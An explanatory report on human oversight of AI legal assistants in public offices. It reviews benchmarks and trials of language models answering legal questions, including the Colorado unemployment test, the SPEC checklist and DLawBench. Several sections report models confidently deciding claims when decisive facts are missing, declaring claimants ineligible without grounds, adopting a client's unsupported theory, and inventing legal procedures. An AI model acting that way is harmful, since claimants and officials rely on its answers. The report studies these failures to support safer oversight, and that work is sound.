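# Human oversight of AI legal assistants in public administration: handling ambiguous, conflicting and incomplete answers

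## What is an AI legal assistant, and what does readiness to oversee one mean?

An AI legal assistant is software that answers questions from public office staff or the public about statutes, regulations and official guidance. It does not issue decisions in individual cases. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words. Such a program can write a fluent paragraph on almost any point of law, but the paragraph may be wrong.

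Public offices are interested in these tools partly because they are short of experienced people. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, reports that Germany had roughly 5.4 million public employees in 2024 and that more than a million of them were expected to retire by 2030. Legal judgment also takes a long time to build. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unemployment benefits in Colorado, cites a California claims processor who said "I've only been here 17 years" to explain why he kept passing questions to senior colleagues.

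### One question, from the officer to the decision

These assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system first finds passages in a document collection, and the language model then writes its answer from them. Designers add the retrieval step because the model's training data stops at a certain date and may not include the provision that governs the case.

A test case from Afane and colleagues illustrates the steps. An employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, citing its budget, and the worker quits within a week. The local rate for the job is $32 to $38. The adjudicator must decide whether the worker is eligible for unemployment benefit. Under Colorado's rules, the worker is eligible only if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. To judge whether the cut was unreasonable, the adjudicator must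 consider, among other things, whether it affected one person or everyone in the same class of work, and the employer's financial condition.

Suppose a benefits officer puts this question to an assistant. She types in what the file contains, and the file contains nothing about an objection. An error can therefore arise before the assistant answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* calls a question underspecified when it lacks information the answer needs, and people who do not know which facts matter are prone to ask such questions. A hurried officer may also leave out something she does know, such as the fact that the cut was permanent. The assistant may also misinterpret what she needs. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, which drew on conversation logs from a RAG system covering British government web pages, found that this can happen when a tool answers straight away.

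The next step is retrieval. The office or its supplier has already cut the statutes, regulations and guides into short passages and converted each one into a string of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts her question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. These passages may be out of date because the collection still holds last year's guide. They may be incomplete because a rule and its exception were cut into separate passages and the search found only one. Or they may come from a related rule, here the one on lost overtime pay, which resembles the question in wording but sets a different test. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two precautions: splitting pages along their headings, so that each passage keeps its context, and weighting document types, so that more current and relevant pages rank higher.

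The software then passes the question and the passages to the language model and instructs it to answer only from the passages. The model composes new sentences, so it can drop a condition, turn a "may" into a "must", or produce a hallucination, which is content the sources do not support, such as an invented provision or procedure. Demetriou (2026), in *Assessing ChatGPT's legal reasoning in statutory land consolidation*, put 100 questions on Cypriot land law to ChatGPT as it stood in April 2024. The faults he lists include omitted exceptions, loose words such as "generally" where the law is precise, another body's decisions attributed to the minister, and plausible procedures that do not exist.

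Such errors can occur even when retrieval is good. Afane and colleagues point out that a model can be given the correct rule and still reach a conclusion on incomplete evidence. In the pay-cut case, it might write that the worker is eligible because $25 is far below the local rate, and so take the objection for granted. Some systems, including the Government Digital Service's, automatically check the draft before the user sees it, but the Service concedes that no application of this kind is completely foolproof.

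The officer checks the answer by opening the linked passage, which concerns unreasonable pay cuts and supports the answer. If the requirement of an objection is in a passage that the search never found, she will see nothing on her screen about it. Checking only the cited passages can show that the answer matches its sources, but not that those sources were sufficient.

Finally she decides the claim and writes to the worker. Even if the answer is sound, she can make a mistake at this point by treating a general explanation of the rule as a finding about this worker, or by copying into the notice a sentence that suits a different case.

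### Three uses, and what lies outside them

When an assistant does research for staff, an official asks it what the rules are and reads the answer alongside the sources. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes one such assistant, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises country policy information for asylum decision-makers. In their critical briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) stress that the tool writes new text as well as retrieving existing text.

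When an assistant drafts documents for staff, its wording can reach citizens more directly, because a wrong sentence takes effect once an official signs the draft. Demetriou has in mind routine material such as notices, invitations and explanatory documents. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes a more ambitious practice in two internal control offices in Brazil's Federal District, where staff used free versions of commercial AI tools to work on official documents. In one office, officials commonly had training in health but not in law, yet had to produce documents with legal grounds and statutory deadlines.

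When an AI legal assistant answers citizens directly, no official reviews the answer before they act on it. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, works this way. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official record of its test version, reports that users get links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. This leaves the review to the user, who is the person least likely to know which fact matters.

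An AI legal assistant differs from a system that issues decisions automatically because an official still has to reach the decision. Afane and colleagues report that in 2015 Michigan's automated system for unemployment insurance falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud, and many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. Its designers had given it no means of recognising when information was insufficient. The difference between the two kinds of system depends partly on how people work, however. If officials come to sign whatever the assistant drafts, the office has moved towards automatic decisions even though the software has not changed.

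### Ambiguous, conflicting and incomplete answers

An answer is ambiguous if it, or the legal provision it rests on, can be read in more than one way. For example, an officer asks how soon a claimant must report new earnings, and the assistant replies "within ten days". If one colleague counts calendar days and another counts working days, only the first will treat a claimant who reports on the twelfth calendar day as late.

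Conflicting answers cannot all be right. They may come from repeated runs of the same model, from different models, or from the assistant and an official source. For example, the assistant may give the savings limit for a housing benefit as €16,000 when the regulation in force sets it at €10,000. The officer will notice the conflict only if she opens the regulation.

An incomplete answer omits a condition, exception or fact that the legal outcome depends on. "A worker who resigns loses benefit for twelve weeks" is incomplete if the rule exempts people who resigned to care for a sick relative. Incomplete answers are probably the hardest for a reviewer to notice, since everything in them may be true.

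### Where the doubt comes from

The same doubtful answer can have different causes, and the officer's response should depend on the cause. The model may have written "within ten days" because it dropped a word from the statute's "ten working days", which the officer can settle by checking the source. But the statute itself may leave open which days count, and a better tool would not resolve that.

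Legislatures deliberately write vague standards, such as "good cause" or "reasonable efforts", so that officials can fit them to circumstances. Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge must deliver a judgment even where the law has a gap, and may not declare the matter unclear. An AI legal assistant has no such duty, so it can set out the competing readings and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

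Sources can also disagree with each other, or seem to. Linna and Linna set out the rules that lawyers use to choose between them:

- A higher norm prevails over a lower one, so a statute prevails over a decree.
- The version in force when the events happened governs them, subject to any transitional provisions.
- A law made for the particular situation applies in place of the general law.

These rules are harder to apply than they look because a special law often borrows some provisions of the general law and modifies others. A cross-reference containing the words "where applicable" leaves the extent of the borrowing open to judgment. If an assistant retrieves both texts without their dates or rank, the officer lacks the information needed to choose between them.

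Facts that the user did not supply are a separate cause. Afane and colleagues give it a formal definition. Let R be the requirements that the law sets, and F the facts in the question. The gap G is the set of requirements that lack adequate support in the facts:

G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}

The assistant should give a conclusion only when G is empty, and should otherwise name what is missing. A fact that plainly defeats a requirement is not a gap, because it settles the case the other way. In the pay-cut example, G contains at least the worker's objection. Somebody has to ask the worker about it, because reading the law more closely will not fill that gap. The case also has an unclear standard, since officials may disagree about what counts as "unreasonable" even when they have every fact.

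The last cause is variation in the model's own output. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) call a model stable if it reaches the same conclusion each time it is asked an identical question. They tested leading models of the time on 500 hard questions built from real two-party cases, each with its facts and arguments. The models sometimes picked different winners when asked the same question again, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes the output as predictable as possible. Repeating a question can therefore expose this kind of doubt, but matching answers are weak evidence of correctness because a model can repeat the same mistake.

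### What an office can show before launch

Readiness is a condition that an office can demonstrate to an outsider before the first official or citizen relies on the assistant. It has five parts:

- Tested answers: results from a fixed set of questions whose answers and sources experts have approved, with the pass mark chosen beforehand.
- Escalation rules with named people: a written rule on which doubtful answers go further, who receives them, and who stands in when that person is away.
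- Trained reviewers: officials who have practised on faulty answers, and who have the time and the authority to reject what the tool produces.
- Retrievable records: for any case, the question, the passages, the answer, the model version and the reviewer's changes. An office can prove this by pulling up a trial case on request.
- Staff and money for monitoring: a post and a budget that continue after launch, because suppliers replace models and legislatures amend laws.

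Demetriou makes many of the same recommendations after his test on land law. He calls for systematic human review, logs of every question and answer, links to authoritative sources, staff who can recognise a hallucination, and resources for updates. He also wants the tool to withhold an answer when its sources are missing or ambiguous. He bases these recommendations on the errors he saw, and did not measure how well each safeguard works.

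Many offices would offer only a policy that "a human reviews the output". An officer who opens every source meets that requirement, but so does one who only glances at the screen. The officer in the pay-cut case did review the output. But if nobody had tested the assistant on questions with a missing fact, she had no warning that it might fill the gap itself. Without an escalation rule, she had no designated person to ask, and without records, the office cannot find other claims where the same thing happened.

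Afane and colleagues make a related objection to the phrase "human in the loop", which they say obscures the design choices that the human's work depends on. People may rely too much on a machine's suggestion (automation bias) or dismiss a useful one. To override a wrong output, they need clear signals about uncertainty, which a confidently worded paragraph does not provide.

A public body can also endorse the principle of a "human in the loop" without having a procedure for using the AI tool. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, cites "human in the loop" and the training that caseworkers received on Asylum Policy Search, but confirms that the Home Office had no standard operating procedure for using the tool.

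A more specific policy shows more. In one of the Brazilian offices that Gomes describes, every AI-assisted draft had to go through a three-step human review before the office issued it, so at least a defined procedure existed. For the other office, the evidence of safety is a report that nobody had raised any AI-related problem. Gomes devised the method, taught it, managed both offices and signed that report. Without a count of the errors reviewers found and corrected, the absence of reported problems could mean either that the drafts were sound or that the reviewers missed the faults.

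## How often are the answers ambiguous, conflicting or incomplete?

The available figures come from tests in which researchers asked language models prepared questions, not from records of assistants used in public offices. Most of the tests measure something slightly different from ambiguity, conflict or incompleteness, such as an average score or the agreement between repeated runs, so the method behind each figure matters.

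### Easy questions and hard ones

Demetriou's test of GPT-4 on Cypriot land consolidation law shows how its performance changes with difficulty. Land consolidation regroups scattered farm plots into more usable parcels, so a wrong answer can affect property rights. Demetriou drew 100 questions from the law, its amendments and official circulars, tied each to at least one provision, and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. Two experts confirmed that every question was unambiguous and at the right level. He then put each question to GPT-4 in a new session with no further instructions, to imitate how a non-expert would use it.

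The marking scale had five steps:

- 1: completely correct and clear, with nothing missing.
- 0.75: mostly correct, perhaps with minor omissions.
- 0.5: partly correct, perhaps with significant omissions or unclear language.
- 0.25: largely incorrect.
- 0: completely wrong or irrelevant.

Even a plausible answer could not score highly if it failed to identify the right legal authority. Demetriou, who has worked on land consolidation for 25 years, marked the answers. A colleague with about 40 years' experience was the second rater, and the two agreed on 88% of the 25 answers used to compare their marks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.82, a high value.

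| Level | Example | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts and definitions | What are the two main conditions for a majority decision? | 27 | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Procedure | Can any landowner join the Land Consolidation Committee? | 32 | 83.6% | 0.32 |
| Combining provisions | Can an owner of 8,000 m² of irrigated land transfer it to two children? | 31 | 81.5% | 0.29 |
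| Interpretation | Can a party bring new evidence after the appeal deadline? | 10 | 55.0% | 0.50 |

The average score over all 100 questions was 84%. At the hardest level, the average was 55% over ten questions, four of which scored zero. Given those four zeros, only one set of marks fits the published average and standard deviation: five full marks, one half mark and four zeros. An officer with a hard question would nearly always have received either a fully correct answer or a completely wrong one.

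Demetriou sorted the faults into five types. Overgeneralised answers, which occurred mainly at the two hardest levels, relied on generic principles, some of them from other countries' law, instead of the Cypriot provision. Some answers about procedure were incomplete because they omitted exceptions. Others used loose wording that made precise rules ambiguous, or conflicted with the statute by attributing decisions to the wrong body. The fifth type was invented procedures, typically where a provision was rare or open to interpretation.

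He reported scores by difficulty but not how often each type occurred, so his study gives no rate for incomplete or ambiguous answers. The study also leaves out the badly worded questions that offices receive, because they would have failed the experts' screening.

The study is also limited by having only ten questions. If they were a random sample, five full marks out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of full marks anywhere between about 19% and 81%. The model was an early version of GPT-4. No human took the same test, so nobody knows how a land officer would have done on the interpretive questions.

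The article is also inconsistent about some of its figures. It gives the hardest level 59% in the introduction and 55% elsewhere, and swaps the numbers of questions at the two middle levels (31 and 32). It reports eight zero scores in one place, but its counts by level add up to eleven. More seriously, Demetriou writes in one passage that he first uploaded the legislation and circulars, and in another that the model received no legal texts before the evaluation. It is therefore unclear whether the scores show how well GPT-4 read legal texts it was given, which is close to what an assistant with retrieval does, or how much Cypriot law it had picked up in training.

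### A small share of very bad answers

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, covering questions that citizens ask about British public services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK for the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London. They used a language model to write questions and reference answers from each page, on behalf of imagined people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. They modelled the phrasing on posts in public forums, mainly Reddit, to make the questions sound natural. The result was 22,066 pairs of questions and answers, and three people checked a sample of 100.

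The 11 models in the test answered only part of this collection. Each of the four ChatGPT models answered 500 questions, and each of the other seven answered 7,355. They answered without searching GOV.UK, so the results do not show how GOV.UK Chat performs, which the Government Digital Service built to retrieve official pages before answering.

To score the answers, a small language model split each one into single claims and checked every claim against the reference answer. The score combines two quantities:

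- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- Recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, capped at 1
- Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference answer contains four facts and supports three of the model's six claims, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.6.

When the models were given no sample answers, their average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. The medians were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because at least half of its answers matched the reference almost completely while a minority scored low enough to pull the average down.

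Majithia and colleagues call this a "long tail", meaning the low end of the scores rather than rare questions. The published results compare models and prompting styles, not common and rare questions, so they can't be used to tell whether rare questions produce more errors.

The Open Data Institute published some of the bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could have led a parent to spend money needlessly. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland, where it is not. The same model's answer to a small charity gave the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without requesting the charity's legal form, which determines which return is due and when. That answer is incomplete because the deadline is right for only some taxpayers.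 Both models are fairly small and anyone can download them, but their average scores were no worse than those of the ChatGPT models.

The institute also criticises the models for almost never responding that they do not know the answer. Without sample answers, they declined to answer between 0% and 1.4% of the questions. However, the questions came from pages that contain the answers, so a good assistant should have answered nearly all of them. The count also did not treat a disclaimer or a suggestion to consult an expert as declining. The low rate is more worrying for models that had some very low scores. Unlike the Colorado unemployment benchmark, the test was not designed to measure what happens when a decisive fact is missing.

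A related complaint is that the answers were too long. On average, they contained between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference answers, and the institute warns that unrelated material can overwhelm people. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether readers missed the fact they needed.

The institute's suggestion that shorter answers are less accurate is also uncertain. The researchers showed the models three sample exchanges rather than telling them to be brief. Six models then wrote less, and five of those six scored slightly lower, by about 0.006 to 0.045.

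The score is a poor measure of incompleteness because it counts the supported claims in an answer, not the reference facts the answer covers. For example, a reference answer might contain four facts, one of which is an exception. An answer that leaves out the exception but splits one of the other facts into two claims still contains four supported claims and scores a perfect 1. Something like this probably happened, because Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score even though its answers contained, on average, nearly 17 more claims than reference answers of about 500 characters. That score would be hard to achieve if each claim had needed a separate supporting fact.

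### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models sometimes pick a different winner when asked the same hard legal question twice. A later, larger test measured how this inconsistency varies with the task. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025), written by the researcher who ran the test, summarises its 12,000 runs of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Each model did each task 1,000 times, under settings chosen to make its output as consistent as possible.

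The researcher counted answers as the same if they had the same meaning, so "No" and "Unenforceable" matched when the question was whether a clause was enforceable. For a complex task, both the reasoning and the outcome had to match. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: multiple-choice questions like those in a bar examination | 97–100% | 97–100% |
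| Analysis: applying legal principles to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research: finding and citing authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

Some of these differences are not conflicts in the sense used here, because two different lists of authorities can both be correct, and two answers can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The research figures in particular probably overstate how often one answer contradicts another. The knowledge figures may understate it, because a model can give only a few different answers to a multiple-choice question, whereas officers ask questions in their own words and want an explanation.

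Even so, the most consistent model, Claude Opus 4, reached a different conclusion about once in fifteen attempts on the simpler tasks. If fifteen benefits officers put the same question to such a tool, one of them might tell a claimant something different from the rest. The researcher argues that this variation is random, whereas human inconsistency tends to follow patterns, such as those caused by fatigue. If so, a supervisor cannot predict which officer will get the different answer.

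*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found similar variation in another legal task, extracting the legal issues from court judgments. A model processed the same 50 judgments twice with identical settings. The two runs agreed on the issues with an F1 of 78.3%, which means roughly that 78 of every 100 issues in one run had a match in the other. Where the issues matched, agreement on the legal references was 73.2%. For citations, the two runs differed from each other as much as the model differed from human annotators. An officer who sees three provisions cited under an answer should therefore not assume that a second run would cite the same three.

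Repeating a question word for word can also fail to reveal conflicting answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, on 30 questions about contracts, asking each question three times under each of four ways of setting up the request. The three repeats always agreed, but changing the set-up changed as many as 24 of 90 paired answers. Only 20 of the 30 questions kept the same answer throughout, and four of those 20 answers were wrong every time.

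### Changing the wording or the model

Two officers with the same problem will rarely type the same words. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of words, a common issue in interpreting statutes, and phrased each question in nine ways without changing its content. Every model gave inconsistent answers across the nine versions. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the greatest possible change), a version built on disagreement and negation shifted GPT-4's judgments by up to 0.56.

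When a provision can be read in two ways, the wording of an officer's question may determine which reading the AI assistant gives her. The answer will not look ambiguous, because it presents that reading as the rule. A colleague who words the question differently may get the other reading.

The wording of a question also affects AI models' answers outside law. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a paper with the same main title as the National Law Review article, describes tests of 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. The answers changed with the wording, even though the researchers strictly checked that each rewording kept the original meaning and removed randomness from the models' output.

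Answers can also change over time. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions of statutory or textual interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. She concluded that the responses were arbitrary and inconsistent over time.

Different models can also disagree systematically. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity arises and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Neither answer is simply an error, because the question is about what to do as much as what the law is. But each model was highly consistent, so an office that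 used only one would have had no sign that the point was open to dispute.

None of these researchers counted how many answers a reader could interpret in more than one way. There is evidence that ambiguous answers occur, but no rate that an office could use.

### Missing and misused facts

The charity in the British test did not mention its legal form. People often leave out such facts, and an assistant could in principle ask for them. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask the right questions and then use the replies properly. It used 461 court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under United States law. Legal experts wrote two versions of each case, one with what the client believed and one with what the court found.

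A simulated client answered questions from the first version. The model under test interviewed this client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo, which a panel of other language models scored against both versions. GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models, and its scores out of 1 show where the work went wrong:

- It scored 0.84 for gathering the relevant facts.
- It scored 0.58 for asking the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary.
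- It scored 0.58 for treating the facts correctly in the memo, for example by presenting a disputed fact as disputed.
- It scored 0.54 for resolving the legal issues.

The main result is the average of the last two, 0.56. The models included many facts in the memo without reaching the right analysis. This happened more with weaker models. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 0.77 for gathering facts but 0.33 for resolving the issues.

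Zhang and colleagues illustrate one way this happens. A client explains why they believe an agreement is invalid. The model accepts the theory, asks questions that invite the client to confirm it, and includes the unsupported conclusion in its memo. More questions of this kind would not have helped, because they do not test the theory.

The same could happen in the pay-cut case from Colorado. The worker might say, "They knew I wasn't happy about it." An assistant might ask how unhappy he was and how much money he lost, and then write that he objected to the cut, even though he may never have said anything to his employer. The officer would then read the objection as an established fact, in a paragraph that appears to rest on a thorough interview.

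A check for hallucinations would catch only some of these faults. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on whether the interview supported the claims in its memo, far above its score for legal analysis. A memo can be largely faithful to what the client said and still choose the wrong legal route. Specialised training did not guarantee better results either, since LegalOne-8B, a model built for law, came last on every measure.

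The models did worse when clients deferred to them or were reluctant to elaborate. People asking public offices for help may do the same if they are unsure which details matter, or are ashamed or afraid.

Each score averages many separate points in a memo, so the scores don't show what share of memos were safe to use. Language models did the scoring, although none scored models from its own supplier. The cases came from court opinions, and about 69% of the facts in a typical case were in dispute, so routine applications are probably simpler. But the model had ten turns to ask questions, whereas many office tools answer at once.

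### How far the results apply to newer models

Of these tests, *DLawBench* covers the most recent leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The Open Data Institute's test included ChatGPT 5.2 but used smaller models from Anthropic and Google (Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash). Suppliers have since released newer models.

None of the work described here repeats the older findings on current models. The older findings include those from the Cyprus test (a GPT-4 version from March 2023), the 12,000-run test (four models available in 2025), the nine-way rewording test and the contract experiment. The 2026 contract test with twelve requests per question is recent, but the model described above was small.

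Newer models would probably do better on many of the same questions. In *DLawBench*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.56 for legal reasoning, up from 0.50 for GPT-5.2. In the British test, ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher average and median than ChatGPT 4o, but its scores varied about as much (a standard deviation of 0.33 against 0.32). The newer model still gave some bad answers, which an office that looks only at averages could miss.

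The history of commercial legal research tools is also a reason to be cautious about suppliers' claims. *Hallucination‐Free* (Magesh, 2025) examined AI products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The companies had claimed that techniques such as RAG largely prevent hallucination, but they had published no empirical evidence for this, and their marketing often left "hallucination" undefined. The study's results concern earlier products, so they cannot be used as error rates for the tools on sale now.

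### What the rates can tell another office

An office's error rate depends heavily on its mix of questions. If Demetriou's scores applied exactly, a model would average about 94% at an enquiry desk where 90% of questions are basic and 10% interpretive. The same model, working with the same law, would average about 64% in an appeals unit where 20% are basic and 80% interpretive. A supplier's single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to either office unless the supplier also states the mix of questions used to measure it.

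Language could matter as well, but the evidence is weak. Demetriou attributes the drop on harder questions mainly to using Greek documents with a model trained in English. But he did not run the test in English, and the model scored 98% on the basic questions under the same conditions, so language alone cannot explain the drop. Majithia and colleagues tested only English and list Welsh as future work. An office that works in a smaller language therefore cannot simply adopt any of these figures.

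Differences in the office's own law are even harder to allow for. In Cyprus the model filled gaps with principles from elsewhere, and in the British test Qwen3-32B offered a grant to someone in the wrong part of the country. Both errors are likely where a local rule differs from a better-known one, so results from another jurisdiction are a poor guide to how a model will handle local exceptions. Retrieval may reduce such errors by giving the model the right text, but neither study shows by how much. The British test did not use retrieval, and it is unclear whether the model in the Cyprus study was given the law.

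## Can the assistant be made to say that facts are missing?

An officer can look for a missing fact only if she knows it is missing. Most tests of legal AI cannot show whether an assistant would warn her, because all their questions have answers. In the Colorado unemployment benefit test by Afane and colleagues, however, the right response to more than half of the questions is that nobody can decide yet.

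### 250 questions from Colorado

Colorado's labour department gave the researchers access to the guide it uses to teach adjudicators when they have enough information to decide. They used this guide and the governing law to write 250 questions about quitting, dismissal for misconduct, availability for work and other conditions for receiving benefits. In 56% of the questions, they deliberately left out one to four decisive facts. For example, a dismissal for drug use at work has to meet five statutory requirements, and one version of that case omits the facts for one of them.

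Four systems received the same legal materials and answered the questions. A response was correct if it gave the right outcome on a complete case or withheld a conclusion on an incomplete one. The researchers first used an ordinary prompt and then, for three of the systems, a longer one with instructions to withhold a conclusion when a critical fact was missing.

| System | Complete cases, ordinary prompt | Incomplete cases, ordinary prompt | Complete cases, told to withhold | Incomplete cases, told to withhold |
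|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

The systems withheld a conclusion in an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases when given the ordinary prompt. An office that tested them only on complete cases would have seen scores of 84% to 90% and missed the problem.

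Cases with a single missing fact were the hardest to recognise as incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM withheld judgement in 7% of them, whereas GPT 5.2 withheld judgement in 70% of the cases with four missing facts. The errors could also hurt claimants. Sonnet 4.5 declared the worker ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

The request for a "clear determination" in the ordinary prompt probably made the systems more likely to decide. But a busy officer may well word a request the same way.

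A more capable model is not necessarily more cautious. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which models silently assumed a value for missing information 41.1% of the time. It also cites *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that training models to reason made them withhold answers 24% less often on average, even as it improved their scores on reasoning tests.

### The price of an instruction

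The simplest remedy is to tell the model to withhold a decision when facts are missing, as the longer prompt did. GPT 5.2 then did so in 90% of incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it also withheld decisions on claims it could have decided.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the share of cases that lack a decisive fact. If that share is p, GPT 5.2's overall accuracy is:

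- Ordinary prompt: 0.85 × (1 − p) + 0.30 × p
- Told to withhold: 0.68 × (1 − p) + 0.90 × p

The instruction lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points on complete cases and raises it by 60 on incomplete ones. If p is the share of cases that are incomplete, overall accuracy rises only if 0.60p is greater than 0.17(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 0.17 ÷ 0.77, or about 22%. If 10% of cases were incomplete, accuracy would fall from about 80% to 70%. In the test, where 56% were incomplete, it rises from 54% to 80%.

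This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a decision without the necessary facts is instead five times as bad as an error on a complete case, the threshold drops to about 5%. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, uses a similar weight to compare wrong legal citations with unnecessary reviews, but knows of no empirical estimate of what it should be. An office would have to choose its own weight.

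The share of incomplete cases in real work is also uncertain. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight Colorado adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of the claims they handled in a trial. At that share, the instruction would raise GPT 5.2's accuracy from about 37% to 87%. However, the trial covered only workers who had quit, and adjudicators may ask for facts that turn out not to be decisive. In an office that mostly handles undisputed layoffs, the share could be below the 22% threshold.

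The effect on complete cases also varied by model. Gemini 3 gained 50 points on incomplete cases and lost only two on complete ones, while Sonnet 4.5 improved on both. An office therefore has to test the model it intends to use on both kinds of case.

More elaborate prompting did not remove the trade-off. Afane and colleagues combined the longer prompt with five established techniques, such as making GPT 5.2 reason in steps or having several copies of it debate. With these techniques, the model withheld judgment in only 49% to 64% of incomplete cases. Adding explicit instructions to look for gaps raised this to between 84% and 96%, but lowered accuracy on complete cases to between 50% and 74%.

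### A checklist before the conclusion

The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the search for missing facts a separate task. It looks for the gap defined earlier, the legal requirements that the stated facts do not satisfy, in five steps:

1. Retrieve the requirements. The system copies the relevant provisions, guidance and case law word for word, and keeps the parts of each requirement together.
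2. Build a checklist. The model lists the required elements, the considerations in the guide and the principles from case law, without assessing the claim.
3. Compare it with the facts. In a separate step, the model marks each item as satisfied, quoting the relevant fact, or as unaddressed. It also judges whether an unaddressed item could change the outcome.
4. Review independently. The model checks the list and the comparison again, and can overturn the earlier marks.
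5. Decide or name the gap. If no critical gap remains, the system gives a conclusion. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the information needed.

The system accepts a stated fact without proof unless another stated fact contradicts it. An unstated fact remains unknown and counts for neither side. If the worker and the employer disagree about a decisive fact, that is also a gap.

The case of the worker who quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour shows how this works. Afane and colleagues do not publish a checklist for this case, but applying their rules by hand gives something like this:

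| Requirement or consideration | Stated facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The worker objected to the cut | None | Missing |
| The worker did not accept the new terms | Quit within a week | Probably satisfied, but only by inference |
| The cut was unreasonable: one worker or the whole class? | None | Missing |
| The cut was unreasonable: the employer's finances | "Budget constraints" | Reason given, no detail |
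| The cut was unreasonable: economic conditions | Local rate of $32 to $38 | Partly covered |
| The cut was unreasonable: did similar workers accept it? | None | Missing |

The assistant should withhold its conclusion and suggest asking the worker whether, when and how he objected. It should also suggest asking the employer who else had their pay cut. The other considerations are less clear-cut, because the review step requires judging which of them could change the outcome.

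SPEC scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, which had withheld in only 8% of incomplete cases with the ordinary prompt and 44% with the longer one. SPEC still failed to withhold in about 15 of the 140 incomplete cases.

The researchers also tested simpler versions. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70% when they merged the independent review with the comparison, to 73% when they merged the checklist with the comparison, and to 75% when they combined all three tasks in one step. These three results differ by only a few cases, so they support keeping the tasks separate more strongly than they support the researchers' conclusion that the review contributes most.

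*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) suggests why it helps to separate judging a question from answering it. It found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when simply asked to answer. SPEC requires the model to make that judgment before it can answer.

### From constructed gaps to real files

Afane and colleagues made their incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones. In real files, a worker's statement may be vague, the two sides may contradict each other, or officials may disagree about whether a fact matters. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested SPEC on such files.

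The test also covers only one benefit in one state. SPEC depends on a guide that lists the decisive facts for each type of claim, so an office without such a guide would have to write one first. Colorado's guide is not public, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the work. The researchers tested SPEC only on questions they had written themselves.

No working adjudicator used SPEC. The closest field evidence comes from the trial by Magesh and colleagues, which tested a different tool that suggests topics and drafts follow-up questions. The eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. On average, the tool saved four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts had used the tool saw no overall improvement.

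The result was better for two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers clearly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Help in finding gaps may therefore be most useful to staff who would otherwise overlook them, but two people are too few to establish this.

### Newer models and the right question

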